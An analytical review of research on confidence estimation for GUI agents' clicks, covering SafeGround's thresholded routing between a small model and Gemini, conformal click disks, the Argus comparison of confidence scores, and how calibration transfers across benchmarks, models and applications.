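SafeGround's best-known result comes from a system in which a small model carries out a click if its confidence passes a threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro handles the rest. Wang and colleagues used a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro to set the threshold and the other 1,265 tasks for testing. Gemini alone was correct on 53.28 per cent of the test tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | Small model alone | With Gemini, limit 34% | With Gemini, limit 42% | With Gemini, limit 50% |
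|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41 | 58.66 | 55.73 | 52.41 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.45 | 53.44 | 52.02 | 47.35 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58 | 53.68 | 53.04 | 47.91 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.69 | 55.18 | 53.60 | 49.17 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.79 | 55.18 | 53.99 | 50.67 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88 | unattainable | unattainable | 49.96 |

With Holo1.5-7B and a limit of 34 per cent, the system gets 58.66 per cent of clicks right, 5.38 points more than Gemini alone. That is 742 correct clicks, compared with 674 for Gemini and 663 for Holo alone. Holo therefore got 68 more clicks right than Gemini would have on the tasks it kept, and Gemini got 79 more right than Holo would have on the tasks it received. The system beats both models because the threshold sends tasks to the one more likely to get them right.

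The 68-click lead is unlikely to be luck alone. Even if Holo and Gemini had disagreed about every task, chance would typically shift the difference by only about 36 clicks. But the lead comes from the best of 27 combinations of model and limit. With the other four models that can meet the 34 per cent limit, the lead over Gemini is between 0.2 and 1.9 points.

The comparison also depends on how well Gemini does by itself. The prompt required answers in pixels rather than on a scale from 0 to 1000, and Kumar and colleagues found that a later version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mixed up scales in about 10 per cent of its clicks. A prompt that suited the model better might have narrowed the gap. Stronger experts are also now available, such as GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping. With an expert that good, letting Holo carry out clicks at an error rate of up to 34 per cent would probably lower the system's accuracy,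 and the main reason to do it would be lower cost.

The error limit covers only the clicks that Holo carries out, not Gemini's. The system as a whole is 58.66 per cent accurate, so it gets 41.3 per cent of its clicks wrong, well above the chosen limit of 34 per cent. A developer who wants the limit to hold for every executed click would need a second threshold for Gemini and somewhere to send the tasks that both models are unsure about.

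### A limit on the average

A 5 per cent limit on errors can hold overall even if the error rate is much higher for some clicks. Suppose 90 per cent of an agent's executed clicks are in office software, where 2 per cent are wrong, and 10 per cent are in CAD software, where 32 per cent are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5 per cent, which meets the limit, but a person who works only in CAD software sees nearly one click in three go wrong.

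Recalibrated probabilities have the same weakness, since a confidence of 0.95 can be calibrated overall but far too high for CAD.

To control the error rate in each application, the developer needs to test each one separately. Certifying a 5 per cent limit takes at least 59 accepted clicks without an error per application, or 1,357 for all 23 applications in ScreenSpot-Pro. The whole benchmark has only slightly more tasks than that, and the agents are wrong on about half of them. Even with enough clicks, the limit would cover only applications like those in the labelled set, and a fitted threshold can fail on new software.

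An average also hides differences between clicks. If half the executed clicks have a 1 per cent risk of error and half have a 9 per cent risk, the average is 5 per cent, so a 5 per cent limit on the average allows both halves. With calibrated probabilities, the developer could instead require each click's risk to be below 5 per cent, which would hold back the riskier half. The choice depends on whether the developer cares about the total number of errors or the risk of each action.

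A limit on errors doesn't distinguish a click that opens the wrong menu from one that deletes a file. *CORA* (2026) instead applies Conformal Risk Control to the rate of harmful actions among those a phone agent carries out, and the user sets the limit. This is closer to what users worry about, but someone has to label which actions are harmful.

### Drawing a circle around the click

Instead of a probability, an agent could report an area of the screen that probably contains the right control. Kumar and colleagues test this with conformal click disks, which are circles centred on the predicted click and meant to contain the centre of the target box 90 per cent of the time.

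The simplest version draws a circle of the same radius around every click. The developer measures the distance from click to target centre for each labelled click and uses the 90th percentile as the radius. If new clicks come from the same source as the labelled ones, a new distance is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of labelled distances, so the circle will contain the target's centre for about 90 per cent of new clicks. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the circle will then be larger.

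The normalised version uses an uncertainty score to vary the radius. It divides each labelled distance by the click's uncertainty and takes the 90th percentile of the results. The radius for a new click is that percentile multiplied by the click's uncertainty. If the percentile is 200 pixels, a click with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a radius of 100 pixels and one with an uncertainty of 3 gets 600.

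Kumar and colleagues give four examples of how much this helps. The last column compares the width of the smaller circle with the average height of the benchmark's screenshots.

| Model and benchmark | Same radius for all (pixels) | Normalised, average (pixels) | Reduction | Width of smaller circle ÷ screen height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, OSWorld-G | 743 | 481 | 35% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld-G | 837 | 620 | 26% | 1.30 |
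| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,469 | 1,076 | 27% | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,124 | 900 | 20% | 1.04 |

Even the smallest of these circles is as tall as the screen. A circle with a radius of 481 pixels has an area equal to 45 per cent of an average OSWorld-G screenshot. On a crowded UI-Vision screen with 71 evenly spread elements, it would contain about 27 of them. An agent could in principle use the circle to check whether a dangerous button is close enough to be clicked by mistake, but a circle this large would nearly always contain one.

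The circles are large because the models miss so often. POINTS-GUI-G-8B gets 34 per cent of its OSWorld-G clicks wrong, so a circle that covers 90 per cent of targets has to reach the target in about seven out of ten misses, including many where the model clicked on a distant part of the screen. On ScreenSpot-v2, where the models are usually right, a fixed radius of 132 to 269 pixels is enough. Some circles may be small enough to be useful even where the average is large, since the normalised version gives its most certain clicks much smaller circles. But the 90 per cent coverage is also an average, and it could be lower among those clicks.

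According to the paper's abstract, normalising can shrink the radius by 40 to 60 per cent when the uncertainty score is calibrated. However, the paper gives evidence only for reductions of 20 to 35 per cent, the range of the four it lists. It refers to an appendix for the full results, but that appendix discusses only Conformal Risk Control and gives no radii. Other combinations of model and benchmark may show larger reductions, and anyone can check by computing the circles with the software that Kumar and colleagues describe.

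For the open-weight models, coverage for both versions stayed within one percentage point of the 90 per cent target. A third version, which trains a model to predict a high percentile of the distance and then corrects the prediction, covered 93 to 95 per cent but needed larger circles.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro, fixed circles meant to cover 95, 90 and 80 per cent of targets covered 92.6, 88.4 and 79.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the calibration and test clicks, but this should largely cancel out if the figures are averages over their 50 random splits. A small calibration set could also explain the shortfall, because their formula uses the plain 90th percentile and the exact method goes slightly higher. They used a subset of 300 tasks for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2, and a fifth of that would be 60. With 60 labelled clicks, the plain percentile is the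 54th smallest distance, which covers 54 / 61 = 88.5 per cent of new clicks on average, while the exact method takes the 55th and covers 90.2 per cent.

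## Does a confidence estimate that works on one application or model work on another?

The method that ranks clicks best on one benchmark is usually still a good choice on another with the same model. There is much less reason to trust a fitted probability or threshold when the software changes. No published study seems to have tested either on clicks from applications left out of the fitting.

Suppose a developer tests several confidence scores on an agent's clicks in office software and finds that a probe ranks the clicks best. The developer fits a map from the probe's scores to probabilities and lets the agent act when the probability is at least 0.95. If the agent then starts work in CAD software, a new probe trained on CAD clicks may still be the best method, but the old probe may no longer rank clicks well. Even if it does, clicks assigned a probability of 0.95 may be correct much less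 than 95 per cent of the time.

### Choosing a method on one benchmark for use on another

Argus, the comparison of 27 confidence scores, tests how well the choice of method carries over. For each of 16 combinations of open-weight model and dataset, Kumar and colleagues put the methods in order of AUROC. They then compare the orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For n methods, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks:

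ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If four methods rank in the same order on two datasets, except that the top two swap places, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 0.8.

| What changes | Pairs compared | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 24 | 0.79 |
| Model only | 24 | 0.69 |
| Both dataset and model | 72 | 0.68 |
| Open-weight model to API-only model, same dataset | 12 | 0.08 |

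The first three rows cover all 120 pairs of open-weight combinations, whose correlations average 0.705. The 0.68 is calculated from that average and the two rows above it. The highest correlation, 0.969, is for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G. The lowest correlations involve UI-Vision.

A rank correlation gives agreement about bad methods as much weight as agreement about good ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance and stated confidence do badly for most of the open-weight models, which raises the correlation but doesn't help a developer choose among the best methods. The AUROC a developer would lose by reusing a choice is a more useful measure. A developer who picked the best method on ScreenSpot-v2 and used it with the same model on ScreenSpot-Pro would lose nothing for either Qwen2.5-VL model, 0.007 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B and 0.041 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A developer who always chose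 the SAPLMA probe would lose an average of 0.010 across the 16 combinations, and 0.080 in the worst case.

But these results don't show that a trained probe works on new software, because Kumar and colleagues fitted each probe and recalibration map on a fifth of the clicks from the same dataset they tested it on. The correlation of 0.969 means that a developer who collected labelled clicks on OSWorld-G would probably find that mostly the same methods performed best as on ScreenSpot-Pro, but it doesn't show that the developer could skip collecting those clicks. An appendix to the Argus paper describes training a probe on one combination and using it on another as a natural follow-up, which the released probes would support.

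### Does the same score still rank clicks well?

A token score has no parameters to refit, so its results on several benchmarks test whether its ranking quality carries over from one to another. The table shows the AUROC of mean token entropy in Argus.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.741 | 0.839 | 0.758 | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.623 | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 |
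| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.647 | 0.722 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.688 | 0.780 | 0.725 | 0.694 |

All four models have their lowest AUROC on everyday software and their highest on ScreenSpot-Pro, where average token probabilities are much too high. A confidence estimate can therefore rank actions better on software where it is poorly calibrated. PACE shows the same pattern. Li and colleagues report that its AUROC for MAI-UI-8B is 0.596 on ScreenSpot-v2 and 0.790 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

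Part of the improvement may come from ScreenSpot-Pro's mix of easy and hard applications, which helps any score that tracks difficulty.

Changing the model matters about as much as changing the dataset. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further for computer use, and that training lowers the AUROC of token entropy by 0.09 to 0.12 on all four benchmarks. Moving from the 7-billion- to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lowers it by a similar amount. On ScreenSpot-Pro, that move also lowers the average AUROC of the sampling scores by 0.277. The average for activation scores falls by only 0.012, but these scores were fitted to new data for each model.

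### What happens to a fitted map

For MAI-UI-8B, mean token probability and accuracy are both about 0.95 on ScreenSpot-v2, so a simple map fitted there would turn a score of about 0.95 into a probability of about 0.95. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the scores are almost as high but accuracy is only 0.494. If the developer kept the map and the agent carried out 1,000 clicks at 0.95, the developer would expect 50 errors and get about 500. (With the higher accuracy of about 0.61 estimated earlier for readable answers, there would still be about 390.)

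Confidence scores can still rank outputs by how likely they are to be correct in a new setting. When Damani and colleagues tested their text model on unfamiliar datasets, its calibration got much worse but its ranking did not.

A developer might try to fix the map using only the agent's accuracy on the new software. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points to existing methods for the case where the overall success rate changes. They assume that correct clicks have the same spread of scores as before, and that wrong clicks do too. Only the proportions of correct and wrong clicks differ. In that case, the correction multiplies the odds of every fitted probability by the same factor:

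factor = (new accuracy / new error rate) / (old accuracy / old error rate)

For MAI-UI-8B, the factor is (0.494 / 0.506) / (0.945 / 0.055) = 0.057. A probability of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, which the factor reduces to 1.08 to 1, or a probability of 0.52. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.85. With 100 labelled clicks from the new application, the developer would typically know the new accuracy to within about 0.05, so this correction needs far fewer labels than fitting a new map.

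For clicks, there is good evidence against the assumption that only the proportions of correct and wrong actions change. AUROC measures how well the scores separate correct clicks from wrong ones, so a change in proportions alone would not affect it. The AUROC of PACE for MAI-UI-8B differs by 0.19 between the two benchmarks, which is too much to be chance even though ScreenSpot-v2 has few errors to measure it on. The scores of correct clicks, wrong clicks or both must therefore be distributed differently on specialist software. Correcting for the change in proportions would still be better than leaving the calibration map unchanged, but the developer should check the result on labelled clicks.

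### When the labelled clicks come from different software

The statistical guarantees for thresholds assume that the labelled clicks and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution, which in practice means the same mix of applications, instructions and screens. Wang and colleagues tested SafeGround's error limits on random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro, which satisfy this assumption by design. A calibration set of a fifth of the benchmark has about 14 clicks per application, so almost every application in the test set also appears in the calibration set.

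A change in the mix of applications is enough to push the error rate over the limit. In the earlier example of office and CAD software, the error rate was 5 per cent only because nine clicks in ten were in office software. If the user divides clicks evenly between the two, it rises to 17 per cent, although neither the applications nor the threshold has changed.

If the developer knows the new mix of applications, weighting the labelled clicks to match it gives a better estimate. This only works for applications that already have labelled clicks. The guarantee does not cover the error rate on a new application that has none.

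An update to a familiar application can cause the same problem. *OpenApps* (2025) varies the appearance and content of apps, including colours and fonts, and finds that agents' success rates fluctuate considerably, which a test on one fixed version would miss. The study does not measure confidence, but a confidence threshold chosen on one version of an app could let through more errors on the next. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring each application separately and rebuilding the calibration set when conditions change.

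### Three API-only models

Argus also covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only eight of its scores work without access to a model's internals. Four compare sampled clicks with each other or with the main click. Two use the confidence the model states when asked, either along with the click or in a second step. The last two measure whether the click moves when the researchers reword the instruction or slightly degrade the image.

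In every combination of model and dataset, the best of the eight confidence estimates was either one of the two stated confidences or the share of five sampled clicks that landed near the main click. The table shows the AUROC for that share and for the better stated confidence.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Samples near the click | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.870 | 0.798 | 0.618 |
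| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.367 | 0.735 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.4, OSWorld-G | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.770 |
| GPT-5.4, UI-Vision | 0.485 | 0.715 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.452 | 0.508 | 0.648 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.341 | 0.731 | 0.695 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld-G | 0.363 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, UI-Vision | 0.369 | 0.651 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.447 | 0.596 | 0.966 |
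| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.313 | 0.732 | 0.856 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OSWorld-G | 0.311 | 0.659 | 0.880 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, UI-Vision | 0.444 | 0.791 | 0.740 |

Results from an open-weight model are a poor guide to which of these scores to use on an API-only model. Kumar and colleagues compared the ranking of the eight scores for each API-only model with their ranking for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the same dataset. The correlations average 0.08, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.22 to 0.37. Between open-weight models on the same dataset, the average correlation is 0.62 for the same eight scores, so the small number of scores doesn't explain the low correlation.

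The correlations behind this average range from 0.88 for Sonnet on UI-Vision to −0.76 for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-G. Much of the variation depends on whether sampling or stated confidence works better. On OSWorld-G, sampling works better for both Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Sonnet, and the correlation is 0.81. For GPT-5.4, stated confidence works better and the order of the scores nearly reverses. A developer who took the best of the eight scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on each dataset and used it on the API-only models would lose 0.10 of AUROC on average. Gemini accounts for more than half of the total loss.

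The API-only models don't predict each other well either, with an average correlation of 0.13. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the scores again on the target model. Running the models is fairly cheap. The ScreenSpot-Pro calls cost about $86 for GPT-5.4 and $55 for Sonnet, though labelling clicks in a developer's own software would probably cost more.

### Why are Sonnet and Gemini so inaccurate on everyday software?

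Sonnet and Gemini are correct on only about 45 per cent of ScreenSpot-v2, against 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 88 to 96 per cent for the four open-weight models. The two low scores probably understate how well Sonnet and Gemini can find everyday buttons. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gets only 31 per cent of ScreenSpot-Pro right in Argus, while the earlier Gemini 3 Pro got 53 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests.

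Kumar and colleagues asked for coordinates as fractions between 0 and 1. With their first prompt, Sonnet gave pixel positions instead in about 10 per cent of answers. A longer prompt reduced this to about 1 per cent, so this formatting problem can't explain Sonnet's low accuracy. The shrinking of large images to 1,568 pixels on the longer side can't easily explain it either, because the average ScreenSpot-v2 screenshot is only slightly larger than that.

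On ScreenSpot-v2, all of Sonnet's scores based on agreement between samples are at or below 0.51, so agreement is almost useless for predicting whether a click is correct. A possible explanation is that the model identified the right control but wrote its position on the wrong scale every time, so the samples agreed but all missed. The published results don't show whether this happened.

For Gemini, the appendices contain stronger evidence of a problem. Kumar and colleagues scored the stated confidence on 273 of the 300 ScreenSpot-v2 tasks they used. They found two groups, and the table shows their risk scores converted to confidence.

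| Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-v2 | Clicks | Mean stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident group | 125 | 0.94 | 95.2% |
| Unconfident group | 148 | 0.00 | 2.0% |

A click's group alone gives an AUROC of 0.97, so the grouping accounts for essentially all of the reported 0.966. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Gemini's confidence is informative. If so, its confidence correctly marked more than half of its clicks on everyday software as wrong, but the model still made those clicks.

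Another explanation is that many of the zeros are missing answers. The same paper reports that Gemini left out the confidence in about half of its replies, which is close to the 54 per cent of scored clicks in the unconfident group. The paper says its software recorded these omissions as missing values, but then only about 150 of the 300 tasks should have had a score, and 273 did. A later step may have replaced the missing values with the highest possible risk.

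The accuracy of the two groups also fits this explanation. The confident group's 95 per cent is about what a strong model should achieve on ScreenSpot-v2. Gemini may sometimes have answered in a different format, omitting the confidence and giving coordinates on another scale. Kumar and colleagues report that their software rejects about 10 per cent of Gemini's clicks because they mix scales, a share that roughly matches the 27 tasks without a score. Other scale errors could have passed the check and counted as misses. The AUROC of 0.966 would then mostly measure how well a missing confidence identifies a badly formatted answer, which ordinary software could detect.

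The two-step version of stated confidence reaches 0.959 on the same benchmark, which is evidence against this. However, a model rechecking its own answer might notice a coordinate on the wrong scale much more easily than a click on the wrong icon. Kumar and colleagues say they have released the API responses, so anyone can count how many of the 148 contain a written confidence of zero.

Confidence stated along with the click has an average AUROC of 0.684 for the API-only models and 0.597 for the two Qwen models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect better self-knowledge in frontier models, but without Gemini the API-only average falls to 0.613, which shrinks the gap from 0.087 to 0.016.

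All of these tests gave the model a single attempt and no tools. Models that crop and zoom before they click make different errors, so their confidence has to be tested separately. There seem to be no comparable results for newer API-only models such as GPT-5.5, though its accuracy has been compared with that of other models.

### Can an agent tell that software is unfamiliar?

A fitted calibration map would be safer if the agent could recognise when the map no longer applied. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *GEM* whether common scores can detect this. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on AITZ, a dataset of Android tasks, then tried to use the scores to tell new AITZ inputs from inputs in eight other datasets.

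Token confidence was poor at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 for phones and 0.57 to 0.58 for computers and web pages. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar inputs also accepted 85 to 94 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Because an agent can be nearly as confident on unfamiliar screens as on familiar ones, a drop in token confidence is not a reliable warning that a calibration map no longer applies.

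Wu and colleagues' method uses activations instead. It represents each screenshot and instruction as a vector, computes the average vector for the training data, and measures every input's distance from that average. It then fits several bell curves to the training distances and treats a new input as unfamiliar if its distance is too far from the centre of every curve. The method identified every input correctly on five of the eight datasets, and its accuracy on the other three was between 90 and 99 per cent.

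The method may separate datasets too readily to be useful for calibration. It distinguished AndroidControl from AITZ with 99 per cent accuracy, although both consist of Android tasks. It may be detecting differences in screen size or in how the annotators wrote instructions, and a method that flags every new dataset can't show where the existing calibration map still works. Its performance also depends heavily on the model that produces the vectors. With OS-Atlas, accuracy on phone data fell to 33 per cent.

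Wu and colleagues observed that inputs farther from the average tended to have higher success rates, so unfamiliar inputs aren't necessarily the ones the agent gets wrong. A developer could use a familiarity check to decide when to collect new labels, but it can't replace a confidence score.

### Studies that change the application or the agent

Some recent work tests agents across applications or datasets, but not for the calibration of clicks. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) introduces AnyAppBench, which gives phone agents the same tasks in different apps of the same category. It covers 52 apps in 10 categories and measures how much success varies between apps. This design is a good way to separate the effect of the application from that of the task, and it could include a confidence score for each action.

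*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) comes closer to testing a fitted estimate. It studies a method that makes an agent stop when it can't carry out an instruction as given. The researchers calibrated the method on only one of two phone datasets, AMEX or AndroidControl, and tested it on the other. With Qwen3-8B, the method handled 66.4 and 65.0 per cent of such instructions correctly in the two tests, compared with 70.1 per cent when they calibrated it on both datasets. This suggests that some fitted signals can work on a different dataset. However, recognising an impossible instruction is a different problem from estimating the chance that a click is correct, and a success rate doesn't show whether a probability is calibrated.

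*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit* tests whether a separate model that predicts an agent's task success remains calibrated when applied to a new agent system. The paper's subtitle describes calibration transfer as "target-specific" even within a single benchmark. A developer who replaces the agent should therefore recheck the predictor's calibration, even if the tasks stay the same.

### A test with whole applications held out

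Researchers could test whether click confidence works on new software by holding out each application in turn. They would train the probe, fit the recalibration map and choose the threshold using only clicks from the other applications, then test all three, unchanged, on the held-out one. For comparison, they would also use random splits with the same number of labelled clicks, so that any difference came from the missing application and not from a smaller training set.

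The score, the calibration map and the threshold should each be tested separately on the held-out application. AUROC computed within that application would show whether the score distinguishes wrong clicks from correct ones, without being inflated by differences in difficulty between applications. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy would show whether the map's confidences are too high or too low on average. The error rate among accepted clicks would test the threshold, but it should be reported with the share of clicks accepted, because a threshold that rejects nearly everything can easily meet an error limit. The researchers should also compare targets of similar size across applications, since smaller buttons alone could make the old map overconfident.

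The number of applications matters more than the number of clicks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a threshold meets its error limit in at least 90 per cent of similar applications, researchers would need to test 29 applications without a failure. ScreenSpot-Pro has only 23. UI-Vision has 83, enough to allow three failures, but only about 66 click instructions for each. If half of those clicks passed the threshold and 10 per cent of them were wrong, chance would typically shift the observed error rate by about 5 percentage points, so some applications would seem to pass or fail by luck. More clicks per application would reduce this variation.

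Researchers could run a first test across applications using the records Kumar and colleagues released for their four open-weight models. They wouldn't need to run the models again, but they would need to match each click to its application. They could also use the records to test across models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so its activations have the same format, and a probe trained on one model could score the other's clicks. For models with different architectures, researchers could only compare scores that don't depend on the activations' format.

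The researchers could then add labelled clicks from the held-out application in steps, such as 20, 50 and 100. At each step they would compare the old map, the old map with a single correction for the new accuracy, and a new map. A developer could use the results to decide how many clicks to label in a new program before letting an agent act on its confidence there.
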